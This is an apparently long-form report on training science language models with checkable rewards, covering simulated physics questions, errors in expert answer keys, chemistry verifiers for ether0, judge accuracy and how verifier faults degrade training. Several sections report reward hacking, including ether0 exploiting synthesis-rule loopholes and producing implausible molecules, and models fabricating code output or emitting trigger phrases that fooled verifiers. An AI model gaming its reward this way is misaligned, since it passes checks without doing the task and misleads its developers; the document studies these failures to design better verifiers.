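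Hsu and colleagues did not try RLVR on the textbook or web questions because they could not easily convert them into a form that a program could check. The textbook questions still worked for SFT. One advantage of worked solutions is that a textbook exercise asking for an explanation can go straight into an SFT dataset. Requiring answers that simple rules can check would exclude more than half the questions in Chen and colleagues' science collection.

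### Questions from a simulator

A simulator can produce checkable questions without any source text. Sim2Reason, a Carnegie Mellon project, makes physics problems from simulated scenes, so people had to write the building blocks but not the problems. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of building blocks. A body is a single object, such as a block or a sphere. An entity is a set of bodies in a sensible arrangement, such as a mass hanging from a movable pulley, with fixed points where it can connect to other entities. A scene is a random combination of entities. Each body and connection comes with a template sentence, so the software can describe any scene it builds.

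The physics engine MuJoCo then simulates the scene. To make a question, the software picks a body, a recorded quantity and a moment, for example the velocity of a block after three seconds.

Random scenes also produce bad questions, so the team wrote two filters to remove them. The first detects sudden jumps in acceleration, which usually mean that a block has hit a pulley or fallen off an edge. It cuts the recording there because the question's description doesn't mention such events.

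The second filter removes questions that a model could answer correctly with faulty physics. Suppose a block slides on a wedge that can itself move. A model might treat the two as a single mass and still get the right number for some other part of the scene, and the verifier would reward it. The software therefore simulates each scene again with one entity missing or one joint fixed, and discards the question if any of these changes leaves the answer the same. This removes about 15% of the questions.

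Prabhudesai and colleagues trained five models with RLVR on simulated questions alone, accepting any answer within 5% of the simulator's. They then tested the models on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school students:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.1% | 20.5% |
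| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 35.6% | 40.0% |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 5 to 10 points, but the gains in these results are about 4 to 7.5 points, or three to six problems out of 77. All five models improved, so the gains are less likely to be due to luck. The 32-billion-parameter model also gained 17.9 points on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

The limit on training was computing power rather than the supply of questions. The team trained each Qwen2.5 model on only about 6,400 questions. Qwen3-30B wrote about 8,000 tokens per response, compared with 1,500 for similar-sized Qwen2.5 models, so the team had enough computing power for only half as many training steps.

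The method depends on having a simulator for the subject. MuJoCo covers most of school and undergraduate mechanics, but the team had to extend it to handle gravitation between bodies, objects whose mass changes, and collisions that lose a set amount of energy. Someone who knows the physics has to do more of this work for each new kind of problem.

### Wrong answers in the key

Answers written by experts can be wrong more often than one might expect. The best evidence comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. Contributors supplied a short answer and a detailed solution with each question, the same material a developer would need for RLVR and SFT.

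*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors, reports more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question. About 13,000 questions were too hard for the leading models of the time, and reviewers with graduate degrees helped reduce these to 6,000 candidates and then to the final 2,500. But the reviewers mainly checked that questions followed the guidelines, and the paper says they did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

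In July 2025, FutureHouse, the developer of ether0, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The audit combined human review with AI analysis and compared the answers with published research. About 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

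The exam's organisers ran their own review and reported a lower figure. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a sample from biology, chemistry and health, and the organisers' estimate for the whole exam was 15.4%. Counting an answer as disputed if even one reviewer disagreed raised the sample's figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. The organisers argue that a single reviewer can miss an old paper or an unpublished laboratory result that supports the answer.

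Selecting for difficulty probably made the problem worse. The organisers accepted questions that the models failed, and a model will nearly always be marked wrong on a question with a wrong answer key. If 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key and models can solve 80% of the others, the filter keeps 5 questions with a wrong key and 19 with a right one out of every 100, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. A developer who removes easy questions from a training set runs the same risk. ether0's buffer tends to lower the error rate instead, because an open question with a wrong key usually scores 0 on every attempt and so never enters.

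Written solutions seem to contain even more errors than answers do, since a short answer has fewer places to make a mistake. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all of Humanity's Last Exam with help from language models. They left 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, 38% had a wrong answer and 66% had a faulty solution. Among the chemistry questions, 33% of the answers were not valid and 70% of the solutions were faulty. Not every fault would mislead a student, because the counts include redundant steps and errors of notation. Notation and formatting made up 40% of the faults in chemistry solutions.

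Zhai and colleagues also tested models on the questions whose wording or answer they had changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% on the original versions to 52% on the revised ones. The rise comes partly from clearer questions and partly from correct answers that the original key would have marked wrong.

SFT trains the model to reproduce errors like these every time a faulty solution appears. In RLVR, a wrong answer key does little harm if the model never gives the keyed answer, because every attempt scores 0 and the group of attempts is wasted. A wrong key does more harm when the model occasionally matches it, because GRPO gives the largest advantages to rare successes.

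### An illustrative cost comparison

No study in this area reports all the data and expert labour that both methods need for the same task, but a rough calculation can show what the comparison depends on. All the figures for expert time here are assumptions.

Suppose an expert needs an hour to write a worked solution and a second expert needs half an hour to check it. A thousand solutions then take 1,500 hours of expert time and, at $100 an hour, cost $150 each. For comparison, Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, an average of $200 for each of its 2,500 questions, although only 550 questions could win a prize and contributors could also become co-authors of the paper.

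Suppose the verifier takes 80 hours to write, 60 hours to test against 600 answers marked by experts, and 60 hours to repair after training exposes loopholes. The total is 200 hours, as much time as 133 worked solutions take. Suppose also that RLVR needs 10,000 questions.

| Work | Expert hours |
|---|---|
| 1,000 worked solutions | 1,500 |
| One verifier, with questions from a database or simulator | 200 |
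| One verifier, plus 5 minutes of expert time per answer | 1,033 |
| One verifier, plus 15 minutes of expert time per answer | 2,700 |
| Ten verifiers for ten types of task, with questions from databases or simulators | 2,000 |

The verifier takes much less expert time than the 1,000 solutions when questions and answers come from an existing source. If experts have to supply the answers, the solutions take less time once each answer takes more than about eight minutes. The solutions can also take less time if the work covers many different tasks. The 1,500 hours they require would be enough to build only seven verifiers, so a developer who wants a model to handle 20 types of problem, with 50 examples of each, would do better to commission solutions.

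Computing adds to the cost of RLVR. ether0's final round of training took 36,864 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $74,000, the same as 740 hours of expert time. If that whole cost were assigned to a single verifier, RLVR and worked solutions would cost the same when experts spent just over three minutes on each answer, though ether0 spread the cost across all its tasks.

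The same figures give a rough cost for hard questions. The final round's 1.3 million attempts cost about 5.5 cents each, so an informative group costs about $55 for a question the model solves once in 1,000 attempts and about $550 for one it solves once in 10,000. Below a success rate of about one in 2,700, a $150 written solution is cheaper than the attempts needed to produce one informative group. This supports Ma and colleagues' approach of saving written solutions for questions on which every attempt fails.

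These prices cover only labour and don't measure how well each method works. They are based on people writing the solutions. If another model can already solve the problems, training on its solutions (distillation) needs far less expert time.

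## What a scientific verifier has to know

The cost comparison above allowed experts 200 hours to write, test and repair a verifier, which would be far too little for some scientific tasks. A chemist who writes a worked solution uses a lot of knowledge without stating it, for example by not proposing a molecule that explodes. In RLVR, the model proposes the molecules and only the verifier can penalise the bad ones. The chemist's knowledge therefore has to be written into the verifier, and the training doesn't reward the model for learning anything the verifier leaves out.

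The questions that Narayanan and colleagues wrote for ether0 needed five kinds of check:

| Check | Tasks | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a stored structure | Converting names and descriptions to structures, predicting reaction products | 190,347 |
| Near match with a stored structure | Identifying a natural compound from its formula and source | 74,164 |
| Calculation from the structure, plus a plausibility test | Molecular formulas, functional groups, completing a SMILES string | 168,290 |
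| Trained predictor, plus other checks | Changing solubility, planning a synthesis | 183,229 |
| Stored measurement, as multiple choice | Smell, toxicity, acidity and six other properties | 15,849 |

(These rows, like those in the team's own table, add up to about 9,000 fewer than the team's stated total of 640,730.) Other sciences also need checks on numbers and formulas, and some use simulators.

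### Matching a stored structure

To compare an answer with a key, a program has to recognise when they mean the same thing. Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026), in *MolecularIQ*, a test of how well language models understand molecular structure, give four spellings of nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3:

| SMILES | Difference |
|---|---|
| NC(=O)c1cccnc1 | Standard spelling, with lower-case letters for the atoms of an aromatic ring |
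| NC(=O)C1=CC=CN=C1 | Shows the ring as alternating single and double bonds |
| c1(cccnc1)C(N)=O | Starts from a different atom |
| NC(=O)c8cccnc8 | Gives the ring a different number |

RDKit, the chemistry toolkit that ether0's verifiers use, converts all four to one spelling. It can do this because its developers programmed in rules for determining which rings are aromatic and how many hydrogens each atom carries.

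For exact matches, Narayanan and colleagues also compare stereochemistry, the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space. C[C@H](N)C(=O)O and C[C@@H](N)C(=O)O are mirror-image forms of the amino acid alanine, and the body builds proteins from only one of them. But if the answer key comes from a database entry that doesn't record the arrangement, a model that correctly specifies it scores 0.

Chemists sometimes treat two structures as the same substance even though their standard SMILES strings differ. For example, 2-pyridone (O=c1cccc[nH]1) and 2-hydroxypyridine (Oc1ccccn1) turn into each other in solution as a hydrogen atom moves between the nitrogen and the oxygen. An exact string match accepts only one of them unless the programmer adds a step to handle such pairs.

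Even the order of the text can matter. In his interview with Latent Space, White recalled a model that did poorly in testing because the team had listed the reagents alphabetically in the training questions but not in the test questions, and the model's whole strategy relied on that order. The team had first suspected the algorithm or its settings.

An exact match would be too strict for identifying a natural compound, because the compound's formula and the organism that makes it rarely determine a single structure. Narayanan and colleagues accept any molecule with a Tanimoto similarity of at least 0.7 to the real one. This similarity is the number of distinct small groups of neighbouring atoms found in both molecules, divided by the number found in at least one. If each molecule has 40 distinct groups and they share 33, the similarity is 33/47, or 0.70. An answer with seven wrong groups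 would pass, so the verifier can accept a different compound from the same chemical family.

### Numbers and formulas

A numerical answer needs a tolerance, and a suitable tolerance depends on the quantity. The 5% allowed in Sim2Reason is reasonable for the speed of a block. For a pH of 7, 5% is 0.35 units, which is more than a factor of two in acidity because the scale is logarithmic. If the correct answer is zero, as it is for the net force on a body at rest, a 5% tolerance is also zero, so even a tiny rounding error would fail. The program also needs to convert units, so that it accepts 4.184 kilojoules where the key has 1 kilocalorie but rejects 4.184 kilocalories.

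The developers of Sage S2.1 Flash gave partial credit for numerical answers and for lists of sites on a molecule. Partial credit avoids a cut-off, but someone still has to decide how serious each mistake is. Suppose a molecule reacts at atoms 3 and 7. One answer lists only atom 3, and another lists atoms 3, 7 and 12. Each contains one mistake, but F1, a common measure of overlap, gives 0.67 to the answer that omits a site and 0.80 to the one that adds a false site. A model trained on F1 would learn to include doubtful sites, which may not suit a chemist who has to test each one.

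To compare formulas, a verifier may need to know how their symbols are related. The energy of a photon can be written as E = hf, where f is its frequency, or as E = ħω. The two are equal because ħ = h/2π and ω = 2πf. A general algebra program treats f and ω as unrelated, so it reports that the formulas differ. Substituting random numbers for the letters, another common test, gives the same wrong result. Someone has to give the program these relations or replace it with a judge model that has learned the physics.

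### How often answer-checkers are right

Rule-based checkers miss many correct answers in science. Huang and colleagues found that such checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general-science questions, so a model that answered every question correctly would have been rewarded only about half the time. The team also trained a judge model to recognise equivalent answers, but a model in training later learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted.

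To measure a verifier's accuracy, researchers give it a question, a reference answer and a response, and compare its verdict with a human one. Two such tests from 2025 are both called VerifyBench. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one as covering general, logical and mathematical reasoning, with 2,000 items and a harder set of 1,000. The other has 4,000 expert-level questions in science, engineering and mathematics. The paper objects that existing tests cover too few sciences and include multiple-choice questions, which don't need a specially designed verifier.

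Their own test, SCI-VerifyBench, has 500 items in each of five areas. Eight models wrote more than 100,000 responses to about 15,000 questions. For some questions, the team also had models rewrite the correct answer in an equivalent form, for example by rearranging a formula. Five language models then judged the answers, and the team kept items on which they disagreed. At least two people with a degree labelled each of those items, and the test includes only items on which the human experts agreed. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the experts':

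| Judge | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | All five areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 72.8 | 55.6 | 80.8 | 83.6 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 61.6 | 79.2 | 81.8 | 74.5 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 77.4 | 67.6 | 81.6 | 80.6 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5 | 82.6 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 84.9 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 87.6 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 94.4 | 86.3 |

The team selected test answers for disagreement, so these judges would make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers. Physics was the hardest of the five areas for all 18 judges tested, possibly because many of its answers are formulas that can be written in several ways. xVerify-8B, which gives a verdict without reasoning, did little better than chance in physics.

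Zheng and colleagues used worked solutions to train their own verifier, SCI-Verifier. Larger models wrote out their reasoning about whether two answers were equivalent, and the team used the best of this text for supervised fine-tuning before a round of reinforcement learning. The 14,000 training items came from the same process as the test, which probably helps explain why such a small model could match GPT-5. In chemistry, though, it did worse than both GPT-5 and its own four-billion-parameter version, which scored 83.2%.

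Reasoning makes judges more accurate but slower. SCI-Verifier-8B writes about 490 tokens per verdict. At that rate, judging the 1.3 million attempts in ether0's last round of training would take more than 600 million tokens, whereas RDKit can compare two structures almost instantly.

### Counting atoms is not enough

A program can calculate the answers to some questions from the molecule, so these questions need no answer key or judge. Bartmann and colleagues wrote 5,111 such questions. A model might have to count a molecule's rings, identify which of its atoms can accept a hydrogen bond, or propose a molecule with given features. Since a model can reach the right count by a shortcut, nearly every kind of counting question is paired with one that requires the positions of the counted atoms. The team takes the features for each design question from a real molecule, so that at least one correct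 answer exists. Narayanan and colleagues did the same with ether0's molecular formulas.

The formula questions were harder to verify than they looked. White told Latent Space that the team checked each molecule for the right atoms, bonds and number of electrons, and the model passed by putting all the nitrogens in one place and all the oxygens in another. The team wrote rules against such patterns, and the model found others that the rules didn't cover. It proposed chains of nitrogen atoms especially often, including chains of six, although White describes a chain of three as explosive and a chain of four as impossible to make.

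Learned scores had similar gaps. They had let the model add peroxides to reach an oxygen count, and when the task was to make a molecule more soluble, the model added hydrazines (pairs of bonded nitrogen atoms). The predicted gain in solubility may have been correct, because hydrazines form hydrogen bonds with water. But hydrazines are often toxic and reactive, so drug chemists tend to avoid them, and a solubility score doesn't measure toxicity or reactivity.

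The check that finally worked relies on a record of molecules that chemists have made. Narayanan and colleagues searched the databases behind their questions for molecules with evidence that they had really existed, such as a laboratory test in ChEMBL (a database of drug-like molecules) or an official hazard classification in PubChem. The verifier looks up every ring and two-bond neighbourhood of an answer in an index of those found in these molecules.

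Ethyl acetate, CCOC(C)=O, has no rings. It has six atoms other than hydrogen, so the program looks up six neighbourhoods. The one centred on the first carbon is C–C–O, while the one centred on the oxygen in the chain covers the whole molecule. All six are common in known compounds, and the molecule passes. C=COOCC also has the formula C₄H₈O₂, and each of its atoms has a normal number of bonds. But the neighbourhood of its first oxygen contains a carbon–carbon double bond attached to a peroxide, a very unstable arrangement. If no molecule in the collection contains that neighbourhood, the reward is 0.

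### The Bloom filter and its mistakes

The program has to look up dozens of pieces for each of a million or more attempts. To make these lookups fast, the team stored the collection in two Bloom filters, one for rings and one for neighbourhoods. A Bloom filter is a row of m bits that all start at 0. To add a piece, the program uses k different formulas, called hash functions, to turn the piece into k positions in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a piece, it calculates the same k positions and counts the piece as known if all those bits are 1.

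A piece in the collection therefore always passes. An unknown piece passes by mistake if other pieces happen to have set all its bits. With n pieces stored, the probability of that is about

$$\left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

For example, with ten bits per piece and seven hash functions, an unknown piece would pass by mistake 0.8% of the time, and ten million pieces would fit in 12.5 megabytes. A molecule with two unknown pieces would pass about once in 15,000. However, the same piece always gives the same positions, so a model that found a piece that passed by mistake could keep using it.

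Checking the pieces separately is a bigger weakness. NCCCCCC(=O)Cl has an amine at one end and an acid chloride at the other, and the two react readily with each other. No neighbourhood is large enough to include both, so the molecule would probably pass the check.

The check also doesn't limit how often an acceptable piece appears. Narayanan and colleagues noticed that ether0 used too many nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but undesirable in drugs. For the last 50 steps of training, they added a bonus of 1 for correct answers that avoided nitro groups, long carbon chains and several other features. Those features include peroxides and hydrazines, even though the index was earlier meant to keep them out. An index of real molecules can't exclude all peroxides, because some are useful, including the malaria drug artemisinin.

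The check can wrongly reject real discoveries. White had been telling his colleagues that six-nitrogen molecules were impossible when a colleague sent him a new paper in *Nature* whose authors had made one. The molecule is extremely unstable, and White still considers the model's versions reward hacking. But an index compiled before a discovery can't include it, so this kind of verifier favours molecules that resemble those chemists have already made.

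### Simulators as judges

A molecule's solubility, stability and binding strength can't be calculated from its structure by simple counting. A verifier for these properties can simulate the underlying physics or use a predictor trained on measurements. White has a low opinion of the two main simulation methods for molecules and materials, density functional theory (DFT) and molecular dynamics. DFT estimates how electrons are distributed and calculates energies from that. Molecular dynamics calculates how atoms move over many tiny time steps.

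White used both methods as a researcher. One of his simulations, of a proton moving through water, took roughly a million processor-hours. He told Latent Space that all it taught him was which settings reproduced some of water's known properties. To get the behaviour of water at room temperature, about 298 kelvin, researchers run DFT simulations at 330 kelvin. They also choose whichever approximate version of the theory best matches known results. White argues that this amounts to fitting the data, even though researchers present the method as working from first principles. He adds that the catalysts that have mattered most in practice contain impurities and boundaries between crystals, which DFT doesn't capture well.

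His main example is protein folding. The company D. E. Shaw Research designed its own computer chips to simulate folding with molecular dynamics. White estimates that it had at least as much funding as DeepMind. DeepMind instead trained AlphaFold on protein structures measured with X-rays and won by a wide margin.

White was criticising simulation as a way to do science, but a simulator can be useful for training without being accurate in every respect. GRPO compares each attempt only with others in the same group, so if the goal is to maximise conductivity and the simulator overestimates it by 30%, or by the same fixed amount, for every material, the advantages don't change. The simulator only has to rank the designs correctly and get the relative gaps between them about right. It can also score designs that nobody has made, which a database of measurements can't do, and this is a large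 part of van Dijk and Vrkic's case for using simulators.

That defence fails when the goal is a specific value. A material's band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current. Silicon's is about 1.1 electronvolts, but the most common type of DFT calculation gives about 0.6. If the task were to find a material with a gap of 1.1, a verifier based on that calculation would reject silicon and accept a material whose real gap is much wider. Uneven errors also do harm when the goal is the highest value, because if the simulator overestimates the value for one class of materials, training moves the model towards that class.

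How much these errors matter depends on the science. The equations for pulleys and sliding blocks are well established, and the Sim2Reason models improved on real Olympiad problems after training only on simulated ones. White's criticisms don't apply there, but they matter more for new catalysts, where the unusual details a simulator leaves out may be the reason a material works. Computing time is another obstacle. If each calculation took one processor-hour, scoring ether0's last 1.3 million attempts would use more computing than White's water simulation.

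### Trained predictors and unfamiliar molecules

FutureHouse's choice of verifiers fits White's views. ether0's training used no DFT or molecular dynamics, but more than a quarter of its questions relied on neural networks trained on experimental data. A typical solubility question gives a molecule and asks for a version that is one unit more soluble on a logarithmic scale, or ten times as soluble. A network called KDESol predicts whether the new molecule meets that target. Other programs check any other conditions, such as keeping the molecule's central framework or certain functional groups, and a comparison with the index of known pieces checks that the molecule is plausible.

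A trained predictor is least reliable on molecules unlike those it learned from. Training adjusts the network until its outputs fit the measured molecules, but doesn't ensure that they are right for other molecules. Suppose the training molecules have at most five oxygen atoms, and those with more oxygen tend to be more soluble. The network may learn to add a certain amount to its predicted solubility for each oxygen atom, and keep doing so for a molecule with 15, even though it was never trained on measurements of such molecules. It may also rely on a feature that only happens to be common among the soluble molecules in its database.

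The usual accuracy test can hide this weakness because it sets molecules aside at random, and most of them have close relatives in the training data. A stricter test sets aside whole families of similar molecules. For their language model benchmark, Bartmann and colleagues grouped molecules with a Tanimoto similarity of at least 0.7 and reserved entire groups for the hard test set. Testing a predictor on the same kind of split would give a better idea of how it will perform as a verifier.

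Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it searches for high scores. Suppose 1,000 candidate molecules are equally soluble and the predictor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 logarithmic units. On average, the highest prediction will be about 2.3 units too high, so a change that had no effect would look like a nearly 200-fold improvement in solubility. Errors also tend to be larger for unfamiliar molecules, so these are more likely to get the highest scores. Bartmann and colleagues warn that using predictive models as verifiers can introduce bias that a language model may exploit, so a higher score need not mean better reasoning.

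ether0's index of known pieces gives some protection, since it stops the model from moving into completely unfamiliar chemistry. Another option is available because KDESol is an ensemble, a set of networks that each make a prediction. A verifier could refuse to reward a molecule when the networks disagree strongly. This would catch some errors, though networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake.

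### Loopholes in the synthesis task

The synthesis-planning questions required both a predictor and a record of what exists. In June, White (2025) announced a 3,500-word essay on writing ether0's reward functions and "all the ridiculous ways" the team had to avoid reward hacking. In *links for july*, Mukherjee quotes a prompt from the essay that asks for a commercially feasible one-step route to the molecule Cc1cccc(CN(C)CC(C)O)c1O.

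One sensible route would join the aldehyde Cc1cccc(C=O)c1O to the amine CNCC(C)O using a reducing agent. To check an answer like this, the verifier looks up the reactants in a list of chemicals for sale. It also uses the Molecular Transformer to predict the reaction's product and compares the prediction with the target.

The team arrived at the purchasing rule by closing one loophole after another, as White told Latent Space:

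| Rule | How the model satisfied it |
|---|---|
| The reaction must make the target | It started from the target with one atom missing and put the atom back |
| At least one ingredient must be for sale | It added nitrogen, which is for sale but takes no part in the reaction |
| An ingredient that is for sale must take part | It added an acid that did nothing except move a single atom |

The first loophole let the model start from a nearly finished molecule, which might be as hard to obtain as the target. Still, the team was reluctant to require that every ingredient be for sale, because chemists sometimes have a compound specially made. After the acid trick, they required it anyway. White built a huge catalogue of purchasable chemicals, using another Bloom filter to make it fast enough for training. He remembers ordinary supervised training as relaxing by comparison. With verifiable rewards,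 the team trained many models before discovering that the models were exploiting some unrelated detail of the set-up.

Requiring purchasable starting materials could make some questions impossible to answer. To give each target molecule at least one likely route, Narayanan and colleagues built the targets by applying well-established reaction templates to fragments from one supplier's catalogue. They checked answers against a much larger catalogue, ZINC20, so that the model could find other routes.

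The Molecular Transformer, which checked ether0's synthesis plans, is still a weak point because ether0 became better than it at predicting reactions. The Transformer is probably more accurate on the synthesis questions than it was on ether0's reaction-prediction test, because the synthesis targets come from standard types of reaction. But when it predicts the wrong product for a route that works, ether0 scores 0, and when it wrongly predicts the target, ether0 is rewarded for a route that fails.

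The verifier also has no information about yields, prices, or how to run the reaction and purify the product. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge in their announcement of ether0 that the model is of little or no use for setting up reaction conditions or for the steps that follow a reaction. A chemist's worked solution would normally include both the conditions and those later steps.

### Measurements as multiple choice

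Narayanan and colleagues didn't trust any predictor for smell, toxicity and similar properties, so they used stored measurements, which restricted the questions to molecules that someone had already tested. One question lists four molecules and asks which is most likely to have a stability of about 1.26 in a test with rat liver enzymes. The verifier is trivial, but choosing the wrong options takes knowledge of chemistry. If three options looked alike and the correct one didn't, a model could pick it out without knowing anything about stability. The team therefore used Tanimoto similarity to find wrong options that resemble the correct molecule. For questions about which molecule has a higher or lower value, they required a difference of at least ten percentile points, so that a small measurement error would be less likely to change the answer. For most properties, they also made sure that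 no molecule in a training question was linked to one in a test question through any chain of shared questions.

Lucky guesses are the main source of false acceptances. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so if it makes four attempts at each question, 68% of these groups of four will contain both right and wrong answers. GRPO updates the model on all of those mixed groups, although the rewards reflect only luck. Over many questions the updates tend to cancel out, but they add noise and use compute.

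The stored data can also be incomplete. Some questions ask which molecule has a certain smell, such as cut grass. If the people who tested a molecule didn't mention that smell, the verifier treats it as absent, even though other testers might have noticed it.

An open question, such as "design a molecule that smells of cut grass", would remove the guessing. But nobody would have smelled most of the molecules the model proposed, so the verifier would need a predictor the team could trust, or a laboratory to make and test each one.

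## How training against a verifier fails

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that whether a model can learn to trigger an error again matters more than how often the verifier is wrong. A model can't learn to repeat a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question, but ether0 could learn to repeat the peroxides that earned rewards in its early molecules. Random errors mostly slow training down, but a model that learns to trigger false acceptances may stop improving or even lose skills it had.

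### How errors weaken the reward

For a verifier that gives 1 or 0, a common measure of quality is

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers it accepts and ρ⁻ is the share of right answers it rejects. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. J is also the average reward for a right answer minus the average reward for a wrong one, and RLVR learns from that difference.

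Suppose a model gets 2% of its attempts right, and the verifier accepts half of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the verifier rewards 10 of the 20 right ones and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so about 83% of the rewarded answers are wrong. But J, the difference between the average reward for a right answer (0.5) and a wrong one (0.05), is still 0.45. If the errors are random, training can still move the model towards right answers.

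Training is slow, though. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.24 with this verifier and would be 0.14 with a perfect one. The gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is 1.9, compared with 7.1 for a perfect verifier.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies over a whole training run. If p is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, then in their simplest case

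$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so errors become rarer when J is above 0 and more common when it is below 0. In this model, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy, and a lower J only makes training take longer.

The team tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and changing the verifier's verdicts at random:

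| False acceptances | False rejections | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction changed at 0, as predicted. False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same J, but only by 1.4 points. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they don't show whether the noisy ones would have caught up.

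Wrong rewards have done more damage in other models and settings. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a mathematics test, with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, where J is still 0.4. A penalty for drifting from the starting model can also make the loss of accuracy permanent, because a weaker reward signal balances the penalty at a lower accuracy.

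Huang and colleagues showed that rule-based checkers often reject right answers in science. The best-tested remedy is Xu and colleagues' TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks only the answers the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi report that it added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. TinyV's false-acceptance rate is unreported, so it might replace a mild problem, rejecting right answers, with a worse one, accepting wrong answers.

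A wrong answer key needs a different remedy. When Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers with mistakes the model tended to make, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were wrong. A mathematical correction failed even when it used the true error rates. Only checking the answers again helped, and in science that can take expert time.

### Errors the model can learn to trigger

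In a variant of the earlier example, the verifier always accepts wrong answers that contain a certain phrase and rejects all other wrong answers. The phrase appears in 49 of the 980 wrong answers, so J is still 0.45. However, a wrong answer with the phrase earns 1, while a right answer without it earns only 0.5 on average, so training favours the phrase. Once nearly every wrong answer contains it, the false-acceptance rate is close to 100% and J has fallen to about −0.5.

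In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The rewards came from a verifier with one deliberate fault, while an otherwise identical but exact verifier tracked the model's true accuracy throughout.

| Fault in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
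| Reverses some verdicts at random | Rises more slowly |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Rises more slowly |
| Rejects every answer in English | Rises much more slowly |
| Accepts numbers near the right answer | Levels off early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Levels off early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapses |

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% with one that rewarded the word "Certainly" and 0.6% with one that rewarded "python". Accuracy fell less with "Certainly" because the model put the word at the start and then worked through the sum as before. Once nearly every response began that way, all the rewards were equal and learning stopped. To use the word "python", the model wrote code and made up the output instead of doing the arithmetic, and training reinforced this habit.

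Egashira and colleagues measure the average true advantage of responses that contain a trigger. Training collapsed when a trigger was common at the start and the responses containing it were worse than average. If such a trigger was rare at the start, it tended to disappear on its own. The initial error rate alone therefore doesn't predict the result.

The fault most relevant to science is the numerical tolerance. The verifier accepted answers within a fixed percentage of the right one, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, because the model had learned to land within that range. The team then halved the range so that it lay only above or only below the right answer. This verifier made fewer errors at first but produced worse models, because it trained them to overestimate or underestimate. A simulator whose errors all go in one direction might have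 the same effect.

Where models had plateaued early, using the exact verifier for one training step in ten was enough to let them improve, but with a delay. Preventing collapse required using it every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work. If each exact check were a laboratory test, using it for one step in ten of ether0's final round would have required about 130,000 tests.

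Judge models can also be fooled by certain responses. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of a model's responses were eventually just the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses. They fine-tuned the judge on the phrases that had fooled it, which prevented all eight collapses they had seen across two datasets. But a new search found other phrases that fooled the improved judge 9% to 31% of the time.

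A model doesn't always learn to exploit a verifier that accepts some wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programming problems whose tests let some faulty programs through. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by about eight points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems, and that the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow over 800 steps. A bug that passes one problem's tests probably won't pass another's, so training had no general trick to reinforce.

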